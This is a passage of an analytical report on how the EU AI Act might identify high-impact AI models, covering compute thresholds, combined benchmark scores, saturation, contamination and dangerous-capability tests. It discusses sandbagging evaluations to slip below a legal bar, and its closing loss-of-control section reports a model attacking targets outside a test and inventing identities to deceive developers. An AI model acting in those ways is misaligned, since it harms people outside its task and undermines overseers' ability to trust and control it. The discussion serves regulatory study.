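Falling costs matter for regulation mainly because they spread capabilities to more people, including through open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Raschka measures how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones by taking an open-weight model's score on a combined index and finding the first publicly available closed model that reached it. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from China, with a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and the highest-scoring model, Claude Fable 5.2, was at 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Laboratories may have had unreleased models at these levels sooner, so the lag behind the true frontier could be longer.

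The delay depends on what one tests. In cybersecurity, Barry's October 2026 analysis for Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, put GLM-5.3, another Chinese model, six to seven months behind, when the parameters of Kimi K3.1 Pro were not yet public. Tests in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put two slightly earlier open models four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. A forum post, *How far behind are open models?*, found a delay of eight to ten months on benchmarks with private questions but only four to six on public ones. Developers can prepare a model for published questions, deliberately or by accident, so public benchmarks probably understate the delay somewhat.

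Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported in August 2025 that models small enough to run at home, on consumer graphics cards, matched the performance of frontier models within a year.

None of these figures measures how much compute the followers used. An open-weight model can be three months behind and still be far above the threshold. Raschka's gallery lists Ergo as "1.1T-A55B", meaning 1.1 trillion parameters with 55 billion active. At that size, the main training run would pass 10^25 FLOP at about 30 trillion tokens. Some developers already train on 36 trillion, so Ergo could be above or below the threshold. A short delay shows that dangerous abilities will not stay with a few companies for long, but it is evidence against the second premise only if the model that catches up used little compute.

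### Does compute only have to find the leaders?

The best general answer to all these objections is that compute can be used to compare models, even if it doesn't measure a fixed level of capability. Erben and colleagues recommend using it to find the ten to twenty most advanced models at any time. If every developer becomes six times as efficient, training with 10^25 FLOP will produce a more capable model than before, but the developer that uses the most compute may still have the best one. This approach fits the Act's relative definition of high-impact capabilities.

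The main evidence comes from Mertens and colleagues, who estimated how far a model's score on a broad knowledge test depends on its compute, its release date and its developer. At the frontier, compute accounted for 80% to 90% of performance. Efficiency mattered most below the frontier, where the compute that major developers needed to reach a modest score fell fiftyfold. Their results confirm both that small models improve quickly and that the largest developers remain ahead.

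Their other results give defenders less support. Across all 809 models, compute explained only about a third of the differences in scores. Among models from the same developer, those at the 90th percentile were 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th, after allowing for release date. Compute also made less difference among large models, where the threshold applies. For a major developer's model with a score of 50%, ten times the compute would raise the score to about 75% in the smaller half of the sample but only to about 61% in the larger half.

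The study also leaves out reasoning models, and its data end in March 2025. When ten reasoning models were added, progress at the frontier appeared less dependent on compute, though compute remained the most important factor. Some of the figures for closed models are outside estimates, but the main result held when they were excluded.

One of those estimates puts GPT-4.5 at about 4 × 10^27 FLOP, 400 times the threshold. To match it with 10^25 FLOP, a developer would need methods 400 times as efficient, which would take more than three years to develop at a sixfold gain each year. That is a wide safety margin, but R1 was only four months behind with less than half the threshold compute. The margin can therefore shrink abruptly when somebody finds a new method before the leaders have scaled it up. The margin also depends on the leaders continuing to use far more compute than everyone else,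 and Epoch AI noted in February 2026 that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute.

The reply also has a drawback, because it preserves the second premise only by making it relative. It therefore has the same problem as the Act's definition, in which the standard moves. A threshold that finds the leaders gives society some months of warning about a dangerous ability but does not track the ability as it spreads.

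Several popular counterexamples don't refute the reply, which is consistent with a small model beating a large one on a single test or matching the leaders of two years ago. The reply would fail if models below 10^25 FLOP, with all their later training and synthetic data counted, repeatedly ranked among the ten or twenty best when they were released. The tests would have to be broad, with unpublished questions and similar amounts of inference compute for every model. The Commission could designate one such model, but if there were three or four in a year, the presumption would be missing a substantial share of the models it is meant to identify. Outsiders can't run this check because most leading developers keep their compute figures secret, but the AI Office can ask for them from providers of models above and below the threshold.

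## Benchmark scores as evidence of high-impact capabilities

The AI Act sets a compute threshold but also allows finished models to be tested directly with benchmarks, which could identify efficient models that the threshold misses. This requires choosing the benchmarks and combining several scores into one decision. Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025) suggest a method for both in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*. They wrote the paper for the Joint Research Centre, which published it without endorsing it, and they leave open whether the method would be suitable for classifying models under the Act.

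### From four scores to one number

The method starts with a varied set of benchmarks. Each should be widely accepted, publicly available and cheap, which means roughly that one skilled person can run it within three days for no more than $1,000. Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend six but use only four in their worked example:

- MMLU-Pro: 12,000 graduate-level questions in 14 subjects, each with ten possible answers, as described in Artificial Analysis' *MMLU-Pro Benchmark*, a results page from a company that tests models.
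- GPQA Diamond: 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. According to Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond*, the designers kept only questions that expert checkers answered correctly and that no more than one in three non-experts could answer.
- MATH level 5: the 1,324 hardest test problems in a collection from American mathematics competitions, which Epoch AI's *MATH Level 5* describes.
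- HumanEval: 164 short programming tasks. A program runs the model's code to see whether it works.

The other two, SWE-bench Verified and MLE-bench, give models longer jobs in software repair and machine learning.

Next, the regulator runs the benchmarks on many models of different strengths and standardises the scores. For each benchmark, it subtracts the average score from each model's score and divides the result by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores spread. A standardised score of +1 then means one standard deviation better than average, whether the benchmark is easy or hard.

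The third step is to find the first principal component. With only two benchmarks, one could plot each model as a point, with one score on each axis. Models that do well on one test usually do well on the other, so the points form a long, thin cloud running diagonally upwards. The first principal component is the line through the cloud along which the points spread out most, and a model's position on that line is its combined score. The same calculation works for four benchmarks.

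Hobbhahn and colleagues applied the method to 33 models. The first component accounted for 69% of the variation in the standardised scores, the second for 18% and the third for 6%. Most of the variation between these models is thus in their general level. The rest comes from particular strengths, such as a model that programs better than one would expect from its knowledge of science. In terms of the original scores, written as fractions between 0 and 1, the formula is:

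score = 2.60 × *P* + 3.27 × *G* + 2.30 × *M* + 1.98 × *H* − 5.25

Here *P* is the model's score on MMLU-Pro, *G* its score on GPQA Diamond, *M* its score on MATH level 5, and *H* its score on HumanEval.

The weights look unequal mainly because scores vary more on some tests than on others. After standardisation, each benchmark contributes between 23% and 26% of the total. Subtracting 5.25 gives the average model in the sample a score of zero.

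Finally, the regulator chooses a reference model and sets the bar at its score. Hobbhahn and colleagues use OpenAI's GPT-4o as an illustration:

2.60 × 0.735 + 3.27 × 0.439 + 2.30 × 0.476 + 1.98 × 0.902 − 5.25 ≈ 0.98

With unrounded weights, the result is 0.99. Nine of the 33 models reach this threshold, including GPT-4o itself. The choice of GPT-4o was arbitrary, and Hobbhahn and colleagues comment that by July 2025, OpenAI's o1 or Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 would have been more realistic.

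They also offer a simpler version, a plain average of the four scores, which ordinary readers would find easier to follow. It probably loses very little, since the standardised weights are almost equal.

### Where scores and compute give different answers

Two models already familiar from the discussion of training compute show what would change if scores replaced the 10^25 FLOP threshold:

| | DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 405B |
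|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 76.3% | 73.5% | 73.2% |
| GPQA Diamond | 55.1% | 43.9% | 35.9% |
| MATH level 5 | 66.2% | 47.6% | 45.2% |
| HumanEval | 88.4% | 90.2% | 82.9% |
| Combined score | 1.83 | 0.99 | 0.52 |
| Reaches the bar? | Yes | Sets the bar | No |
| Training compute above 10^25 FLOP? | No | Not published | Yes |

DeepSeek-V3 passes the benchmark test although its compute is below the threshold, and Llama 3.1 405B fails it although its compute is above the threshold. Moving the benchmark bar cannot remove both disagreements, because DeepSeek-V3 scores higher on the benchmarks while Llama used more compute. If the bar were above 1.83, DeepSeek-V3 would fail both tests, but Llama would still pass only the compute test. If the bar were below 0.52, Llama would pass both tests, but DeepSeek-V3 would still pass only the benchmark test.

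When benchmark scores and compute conflict, the scores should in principle count for more, because the Act defines high-impact capabilities by what models can do and uses compute only as a proxy. But that depends on the scores being accurate, and Llama's result is doubtful. Meta reported 51.1% for the model on GPQA, about 15 points more than in this run, although Meta may have used a larger set of the questions. Using Meta's figure in the formula raises Llama's combined score to 1.02, just above the threshold.

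However, one version of GPT-4o also scored higher when Vals AI tested it, getting 53.8% on GPQA Diamond compared with 43.9% in the run by Hobbhahn and colleagues. Using the Vals AI score would raise the bar to 1.32, and Llama would fail again. Whether a model near the bar passes therefore depends on who ran the tests and how.

### How stable the ranking is

Hobbhahn and colleagues checked how much the ranking changes when the data change. They compared rankings with Kendall's tau, a number that is 1 if every pair of models keeps its order and −1 if every pair swaps. Adding random errors with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points to the scores gave a tau of 0.91. The 33 models form 528 pairs, so about 23 pairs swapped.

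Leaving out one benchmark gave tau values between 0.91 and 0.93, and leaving out two gave values between 0.80 and 0.88. The choice of models mattered even less. Calculating the weights without 20 randomly chosen models gave an average tau of 0.98.

Even when the overall ranking is stable, a few answers can change whether a model near the threshold passes it. Mistral Large scored 0.94, just below GPT-4o's 0.99. Four more correct answers on GPQA Diamond would have raised its score by about 0.07, putting it above the threshold.

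These checks also cannot detect a failed test run, because the faulty result stays in the data. DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model built on DeepSeek-V3, ranked 31st of 33 with a combined score of −2.66. It got 7% on GPQA Diamond, where guessing among four options would give about 25%. Hobbhahn and colleagues explain that R1 kept running out of tokens while it was still reasoning, before it submitted an answer.

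Other rows also look wrong. The table gives Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, 73.3% on the hardest competition mathematics, slightly more than an early version of OpenAI's o1. It gives Llama 2 13B exactly zero on three of the four tests. Some of these scores may be statistical estimates that Hobbhahn and colleagues used to fill in missing values. The formula's weights come from the same table, so faulty rows affect the formula as well as the ranking. Hobbhahn and colleagues present the exercise as a proof of concept and call for a much more rigorous implementation, so it is fair to judge the method separately from these numbers.

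### Saturation

A model that answered every question correctly would score only 2.60 + 3.27 + 2.30 + 1.98 − 5.25 = 4.90. The best model in the original sample, OpenAI's o3-mini, had 3.11, which left some room for improvement. Most of that room has since gone:

| Benchmark | GPT-4o in the 2025 study | High score by a stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 73.5% | 89.8% (Gemini 3 Pro Preview) |
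| GPQA Diamond | 43.9% | 96.3% (GPT-6 Astra) |
| MATH level 5 | 47.6% | 98.1% (GPT-5) |
| HumanEval | 90.2% | 97.0% (o3-mini) |

The MMLU-Pro figure is from Artificial Analysis, whose list lacks the newest models, and the GPQA figure is from its *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*. The HumanEval figure is the highest in the 2025 study. A hypothetical model with all four scores in the right-hand column would have a combined score of 4.41, so the combined score could rise by only another half point, however much AI advances.

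Hobbhahn and colleagues count a benchmark as saturated when the three most capable models are within one percentage point of its natural maximum, here 100%. GPQA Diamond does not strictly meet this test, because even the best result is 3.7 points short. MMLU-Pro and MATH level 5 do not meet it either on these scores. HumanEval probably does or soon will, since they already thought in May 2025 that it might be saturated.

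But they also let the regulator lower the maximum if a benchmark contains faulty questions. Epoch AI estimates that about 8% of the GPQA Diamond questions may be invalid, according to LabIndex, a website that catalogues benchmarks. If the regulator set the maximum at 92%, the leading models would already be above it and the benchmark would count as saturated. Scores of 96% suggest that the true share of faulty questions is smaller, or that models sometimes match wrong answers in the answer key.

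It matters more to a regulator whether the scores still distinguish the leading models, and GPQA Diamond scores hardly do. In Vals AI's table of September 2026, the top model scored 95.45% and the fifth 93.94%, a difference of three questions out of 198. If one treats the two results as independent, chance alone would typically produce a difference of more than two percentage points. Vals AI has stopped running new models on the benchmark for this reason.

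Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, turn this idea into an index of saturation:

*S* = exp(−*R*²), where *R* = (best score − fifth-best score) / standard error of the difference

The standard error is the typical size of a difference due to chance. When the top five models' scores are close together compared with this error, *R* is near 0 and *S* is near 1. Of the 60 language benchmarks in the study, 29 had high saturation, defined as an *S* of at least 0.7.

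Akhtar and colleagues calculate the standard error as if each benchmark had only the square root of its actual number of questions, to keep very large benchmarks from dominating. Calculated this way from the Vals AI scores, GPQA Diamond has an *S* of 0.97, in the highest of their five categories. Using all 198 questions gives 0.64, which counts as moderate. When they made the same change across their sample, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category, although their order remained much the same. The figure of 29 is therefore rough, but their finding that larger benchmarks hold up better is more secure, since it also appeared when they took the other factors into account.

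Hobbhahn and colleagues propose replacing saturated benchmarks every six months and raising the threshold as models improve. Six months may be too slow, since Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* finds that tests intended to last for years now saturate within months. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test designed to be hard for AI, leading models gained 30 percentage points in one year. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, another recent test.

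New questions are also becoming more expensive. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, model how much a question helps to distinguish leading models as

*d* = *φ*(*θ* − *c*) × (1 − *z*)

where *θ* is the question's difficulty, *c* is the capability of the leading models, and *z*, between 0 and 1, is how far developers or models already know the question. The function *φ* is highest when difficulty matches capability. A question that every leading model can answer provides little information, and neither does one that defeats them all. As *c* rises, useful questions have to come from a shrinking group of experts. Esposito and Zhang support this with pay data for more than 1,000 professionals, in which the hardest quarter of tasks earned a premium about 28 percentage points higher than the easiest quarter. The data come from micro1, a company that supplies such experts and benefits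 if people accept that they are scarce.

More questions of the right difficulty would help, but precision improves slowly as questions are added. Halving the chance error of GPQA Diamond would take about 800 questions instead of 198. Regulators may also be able to learn more from existing questions. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) finds that the transcripts of correctly solved questions still contain information about a model's capability after the scores have converged. A regulator could therefore use an old benchmark for longer, although judging transcripts is less transparent than counting right answers.

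The four old benchmarks can still rule out weak models. Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest stopping early if a model scores below 65% on MMLU-Pro, or does poorly on GPQA Diamond or MATH level 5, so that providers of modest models need not pay for the full set. Saturation does not affect this use, though it prevents the tests from distinguishing this year's best models from the many that are merely good.

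### Leaked questions

Developers collect training text from the web, which also contains benchmark questions and their answers. A model trained on them may recall an answer instead of working it out, a problem known as contamination. Suppose a model could solve 44% of GPQA Diamond without having seen the answers, but has memorised a fifth of them. It will score about 55%, and its combined score will be 0.37 too high.

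Under the AI Act, this error directly harms the provider, whose model may be wrongly placed in the upper tier. But if the reference model is contaminated, the threshold is too high, and capable models with clean training data may fall below it.

One check is to rewrite the questions and see whether scores fall. *VeRA* (2026) did this for GPQA Diamond, turning the 198 questions into 871 variants. Sixteen models averaged 79.27% on the originals and 79.42% on the variants, and none lost more than about two and a half points. This is some evidence that the scores do not depend on memorised wording, but it is not conclusive, because language models checked the variants' answers and *VeRA* does not treat the comparison as a test of familiarity. A model might also have memorised the underlying facts or methods from discussions of the original questions.

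The obvious remedy is to keep the questions secret. Hobbhahn and colleagues mention hidden test sets, which a regulator could run through an online service without revealing the questions. They also want benchmarks to be public if providers have to test themselves, but the same questions cannot be both secret and public. Esposito and Zhang propose protecting the live questions while publishing everything else, including which experts wrote them, how they did so and how the organisers checked for leaks. A regulator could let providers use public questions for a first estimate, reserving secret ones for models near the threshold.

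Keeping a benchmark's questions secret makes its scores more trustworthy, but it does not stop the test from eventually becoming too easy to be useful. Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks. Only four of the 60 benchmarks studied were private, too few to show that secrecy has no effect, but the result is plausible because models can improve at a type of question without seeing the exact questions on the test.

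### Poor elicitation and deliberate underperformance

The failed run of DeepSeek-R1 is an extreme case of poor elicitation, in which testers do not get a model's best performance. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* explains that testers make many choices at every stage that can change the result, which makes any two scores difficult to compare. One of the most important choices is how much time the model gets to reason. In Vals AI's GPQA results, xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast scores 84.3% with reasoning mode on and 65.2% with it off. The difference amounts to 0.63 in the combined formula, more than the gap between GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B.

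Hobbhahn and colleagues want the regulator to prescribe the testing procedure. For GPQA Diamond, a model would reason step by step without seeing sample answers, and the testers would average three complete runs. On tests with longer tasks, the model would get a command line, a way to run Python code and a file editor. These rules are sensible, but they do not specify how many tokens a reasoning model may use, which is what went wrong with R1. A revised procedure should set a generous limit, report how often a model reaches it, and require a new run whenever a score is below what guessing would achieve.

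Hobbhahn and colleagues argue that elicitation need not be perfect, because the method only has to find relative differences between models. This is reasonable if weak elicitation lowers every model's score by a similar amount, but not if a test setup that suits one kind of model greatly lowers the scores of another.

High benchmark scores normally attract customers, but a provider may also want a score just below a legal bar, to avoid the duties of the upper tier. This would be easier for a model already close to the bar. To fall below it through GPQA Diamond alone, DeepSeek-V3 would have to drop from 55% to below 30% on that test, a score close to guessing that any competent regulator would question. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B had a combined score of 1.11, so it would need to get only about seven more questions wrong.

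The early stopping rule makes it easier to fail on purpose. DeepSeek-V3 could avoid the later stages by scoring below 65% on MMLU-Pro, which would take a drop of less than 12 points and still leave it well above chance. A regulator that uses the rule should therefore apply it only to models that are also clearly weak by other evidence, such as published scores or a small training budget.

Hobbhahn and colleagues rely partly on reputation to deter providers from reporting artificially low scores, which would make their products look inferior. This works only while customers pay attention to the benchmark, so it would be a weak deterrent for GPQA Diamond now that some testers no longer run new models on it. Their other proposals are stronger. One would bar providers from training a model on the test questions to raise or lower its score, and regulators could detect violations through statistical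 analysis or whistleblowers. Another would use the regulator's score instead of the provider's if the regulator got substantially better results with the method the provider claimed to have used.

This last rule is probably the most effective, because a provider cannot know in advance which results the regulator will check. The regulator would need access to the model and staff who can run the tests well. Low compute would not justify skipping the check, because benchmarks are supposed to add models below the compute threshold to the upper tier.

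### Whether the tests measure the right thing

An uncontaminated, carefully run test can still be a poor measure of capability. Hobbhahn and colleagues acknowledge this wider problem by citing *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), an interdisciplinary review of benchmark problems by Eriksson and colleagues. Eriksson was also an editor of Hobbhahn and colleagues' report.

Some faults are simple errors. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found that mistakes in the MMLU-Pro answer key reappear in later benchmarks built from it, because their makers assumed someone had already checked the answers. Other questions have duplicate options or no single best answer. Such faults matter a great deal near the top of the scale. If two models differ by three questions and five answers in the key are wrong, the better model may have the lower score.

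Statistics can help find bad questions. If strong models consistently fail a question that weak ones pass, the answer key may be wrong. Stanford AI Lab's *Fantastic Bugs* tested several such methods and found that they detect many errors among the questions they rank as most suspicious, but that the gains soon level off. Different methods also find different errors. They are best used to choose questions for human experts to review, since a question that only strong models fail might simply contain an unusual trap.

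Replacing short questions with longer, practical tasks does not automatically make the measurement sound. Akhtar and colleagues report OpenAI's finding that, in SWE-bench Verified, many of the tasks that models often fail have automatic checks that reject working solutions. Scores on the benchmark also increasingly reflect whether a model saw the relevant software projects during training. Hobbhahn and colleagues include a sample of 50 SWE-bench Verified tasks in the full set they recommend.

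The single combined score raises a deeper doubt because it assumes that capability is mainly one thing. The score accounts for 69% of the variation among the models in the sample, which supports that assumption for them. But the Act's concern with the most advanced models could include one that is exceptional in a single field. A perfect HumanEval result would add less than 0.2 to GPT-4o's combined score, so a model that matched GPT-4o on the other benchmarks could be the best in the world at programming and still score only about 1.19, far below o3-mini's 3.11. A regulator should publish the individual results beside the combined one and examine any model with an exceptional strength. These four benchmarks were not designed to show whether such a strength is dangerous.

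Esposito and Zhang argue that when scores affect regulation or reputation, companies have an incentive to influence which abilities a benchmark includes. In marketing, they would favour tests on which their models do well, but if a high score brought legal duties, they might lobby for tests on which their models look mediocre. This is a good reason to have people independent of the providers choose the benchmarks, as Esposito and Zhang recommend.

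### Measures that still separate leading models

One way around saturation is to combine easy and hard tests on a scale that can grow. The Epoch Capabilities Index does this with the method of Ho and colleagues, whose estimates of algorithmic progress used the same kind of scale. It gives every model a capability *C* and every benchmark a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*, which describes how quickly scores rise as capability increases. The expected score is

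1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

Suppose two models have capabilities of 4 and 5, and all slopes are 1. They would score 98% and 99% on an easy benchmark with a difficulty of 0, but 27% and 50% on a hard one with a difficulty of 5. The hard benchmark is therefore better for distinguishing the strongest models, though the easy one still helps to place much weaker models.

The index doesn't need a score for every model on every benchmark. If models A and B share one benchmark, and B and C share another, it can compare A with C through B. This is a practical advantage over the table that Hobbhahn and colleagues used, where they had to fill the gaps. According to Epoch AI, the index now draws on 59 benchmarks and covers 264 models. The benchmarks still include GPQA Diamond and MATH level 5.

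Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, use such an index to measure the speed of progress. They want a common warning threshold for AI that accelerates AI research, and they set it at progress five times faster than the earlier trend for at least three months. Their example is Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026. It scored 161 on Anthropic's version of the index, compared with 145 for Claude Opus 4.5, released 134 days earlier:

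(161 − 145) / 134 × 365 ≈ 43.6 points a year

Between Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the rate was 16.4 points a year. Progress was therefore about 2.7 times as fast, well short of the fivefold threshold. Anthropic and Epoch AI used different sets of benchmarks, so Anthropic's scores can be compared with each other but not with the public index.

Anterola and colleagues note that measuring the rate of capability improvement is easier than measuring the level of capability, because a benchmark can miss important abilities and still show acceleration. Applying the Act requires measuring the level, or at least a model's distance from the leaders. The index can measure these too, but the results depend more on the choice of benchmarks than measurements of the rate do. The index also stops working if all its benchmarks are saturated, so someone has to keep adding hard ones.

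METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, uses a unit that is easier to understand. Its researchers estimate how long skilled people need for tasks, mostly in software, and then test how often a model completes tasks of each length. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours, though the model itself may take more or less time.

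Time horizons have no natural maximum, but measuring them requires long enough tasks. Anterola and colleagues considered METR's measure nearly saturated in May 2026, because leading models could complete almost all its tasks. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) then used new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, compared with about one hour in March 2025. The horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows roughly tenfold a year. At that rate, a model six months behind a leader with a 27-hour horizon would have a horizon of about eight and a half hours, though the two might be a few questions apart on GPQA Diamond.

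The Remote Labor Index is even closer to ordinary work. It gives AI agents real freelance projects that clients once paid for, and evaluators judge whether the result is at least as good as the human professional's. Mazeika and colleagues' *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), which introduced the benchmark, reports that the best agent at the time succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21% each for Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

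Those gaps are far too large for a few badly worded questions to explain. The ranking also differs between the two measures. GPT-6 Astra has the top score on Artificial Analysis' GPQA list but scores only about half as high as Fable on freelance work. A regulator's view of which model is the most advanced could therefore depend on which measure it used. For a general-purpose model, success on varied and complete projects seems more informative than a GPQA score, although the freelance measure covers only work that people commission remotely and depends on human judgement.

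It is also much more expensive to measure. Repeating the test means running agents through whole projects and paying people to assess the results, which would probably exceed the limit of $1,000 and three days that Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest for a benchmark. That limit makes sense for tests that every provider must run, but the Commission could pay for more demanding ones itself when the cheaper tests leave a model's classification in doubt.

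## From capability to harm: dangerous-capability tests and incidents

The argument's third premise is that the capabilities of the most advanced models bring risks on the scale of a society. A high benchmark score can show that a model is among the most advanced, but not that it is dangerous. To check the premise, researchers test models for specific harmful abilities, run controlled studies of people who use the models, and investigate incidents. The evidence is strongest for attacks on computer networks and much less clear for biology and manipulation.

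### What a dangerous-capability evaluation measures

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something seriously harmful or help a person do it. This is harder than running an ordinary benchmark because models often refuse harmful tasks, such as breaking into a network, and a refusal does not show whether the model could have succeeded. Testers therefore ask the developer for a version without safeguards, or look for wording that gets past them. They also give the model tools and plenty of time, as a determined attacker would.

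Most safety benchmarks measure what a model will do when its safeguards are on, rather than what it is able to do. A strong model that refuses every dangerous request will score well on such a benchmark but may still score alarmingly high in a dangerous-capability evaluation.

As models' general abilities improve, their harmful ones tend to improve too. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) compared models' general scores with their results on safety benchmarks and found that general scores correlated strongly with knowledge useful for making weapons. This is unsurprising, because answering a question about a dangerous virus takes much the same reading and reasoning as answering one about a harmless virus. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has also warned that hacking skills are emerging from general improvements in AI, according to the news site gentic.news.

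However, the abilities do not all improve together. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, compared two OpenAI models. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 100% of the tasks on finding and exploiting software flaws, compared with 85% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. At evading detection, the two were nearly equal, at 52% and 51%. A general score would not have revealed this difference, which matters because an attacker who is caught early does much less damage.

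### Cyber offence

Hacking is relatively easy to test because the model either reaches its target or does not. AISI builds simulated company networks, called cyber ranges, and lets models attack them without human help. In April 2026 it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended network. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 later completed the same attack in two of ten attempts, but no model had yet completed a second simulation, of an industrial control system. AISI said it could not be sure that Mythos Preview would succeed against well-defended systems, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*.

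AISI then built a harder range called Zero Energy. It represents the network of a company doing sensitive research, follows many standard defensive practices, and has no deliberately planted weakness. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two models solved it in every completed run, while a third never did. The figures below come from Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*:

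| Model | Completed runs in which it succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Twelve successes in twelve independent runs would mean, with 95% confidence, that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeds at least 78% of the time under these conditions.

But the conditions favoured the models. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards and that the network had automated security controls but no staff watching for intruders. The network was also smaller than most company networks. A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI intended, so they started roughly where an attacker who already had a foothold would.

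The lack of defenders is the most serious limitation, because a security team might notice an attack that goes on for 15 hours. Because of the setup error, the test provides little evidence about getting into a network from outside. Switching off the safeguards makes the result a better measure of capability but a worse guide to what an ordinary customer can do with the public version. AISI calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling", since the models may be able to do more than this range required.

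OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra as "Critical" for cybersecurity, the top level of its own risk framework. It had rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High. A model is Critical if it can develop working attacks on previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. AISI considers its results consistent with the Critical rating for both Astra models. Irregular, however, found that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. The two evaluators may mean different things by "hardened", and the models had a head start in AISI's tests.

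The danger to society comes from repeated attacks rather than from one compromised company, because people can run many copies of a model at once. If the result carried over to real networks, attacking a thousand of them would cost about $168,000 at GPT-6.2 Astra's median price. A criminal group could afford that, but hiring a thousand teams of skilled human attackers would be far beyond its means.

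The jump from no successes to success in every run is to be expected in a task with many steps. In a 32-step attack, raising the success rate per step from 95% to 99% raises the share of completed attacks from 19% to 72%, although a four-point gain per step would barely show in a general score.

### Biology

In biology, a person can follow a model's perfect advice and still fail at the laboratory bench, so written tests tend to make models look more dangerous than they are. *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting et al., 2025) contains difficult questions about practical laboratory work. Expert virologists with internet access answered 22% correctly on average, even in their own specialities. OpenAI's o3 scored 44%.

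A trial with real laboratory work gave a much less dramatic result. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to attempt five laboratory tasks relevant to work with viruses, using either language models or the internet alone. The core sequence of tasks was completed by 5.2% of those with language models (roughly four people) and 6.6% of those without (roughly five).

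That result does not rule out a benefit, because so few people finished in either group that the trial was unlikely to detect a moderate one. The group with language models did better on four of the five tasks. The largest difference was in growing cells (69% against 55%), though even this could be due to chance. Combining the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that the models made success 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so the models may instead have made success less likely.

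Language models seem to help more with planning than with hands-on work. In a trial of Claude Opus 4 that Anthropic reported in May 2025, people drafted plans for acquiring biological weapons. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who also had Claude scored 63%. The groups were small, and because nobody carried out the plans, the trial shows help with only one part of a long process.

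Developers have responded with precautionary ratings. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical knowledge. Two months later, OpenAI began treating its ChatGPT agent as "High" in biology, although it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm. These ratings are evidence that the developers were uncertain about the danger, more than evidence that the models were dangerous. They also apply the argument for the presumption on a small scale, since both companies acted before the facts were settled.

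Hong and colleagues' trial tested models from mid-2025, which are far behind the leading models of December 2026. Its result is therefore better evidence that written tests overstate how much models help in practice than that the newest models help little.

### Loss of control

Loss of control would require a model that acts against its developer's wishes and can keep people from stopping it. There is now good evidence that leading models sometimes take serious unauthorised actions, but not that people could not stop them.

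Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, AISI gave it ordinary cybersecurity tests in a world simulated entirely by other language models. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that the model attacked targets outside the test more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 did, and that it invented identities to deceive software developers. AISI had turned off the classifiers designed to block such activity, so the results measure what the model attempts without them. A model may also behave differently if it detects the simulation.

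The last point is less reassuring because similar things have happened outside simulations. The unauthorised actions that AISI recorded against real systems and people came from ten test runs. AISI reports 122 runs across seven models in what appears to be the same exercise, which would put the rate at about one run in twelve. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real systems during security tests over the summer of 2026.

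In all these cases the models were working on hacking tasks and went too far in pursuing a goal people had given them. This is different from pursuing a goal of their own across many kinds of work, or resisting being shut down. But the higher rate in GPT-6 Astra counts against the hope that more capable models will automatically be better behaved.

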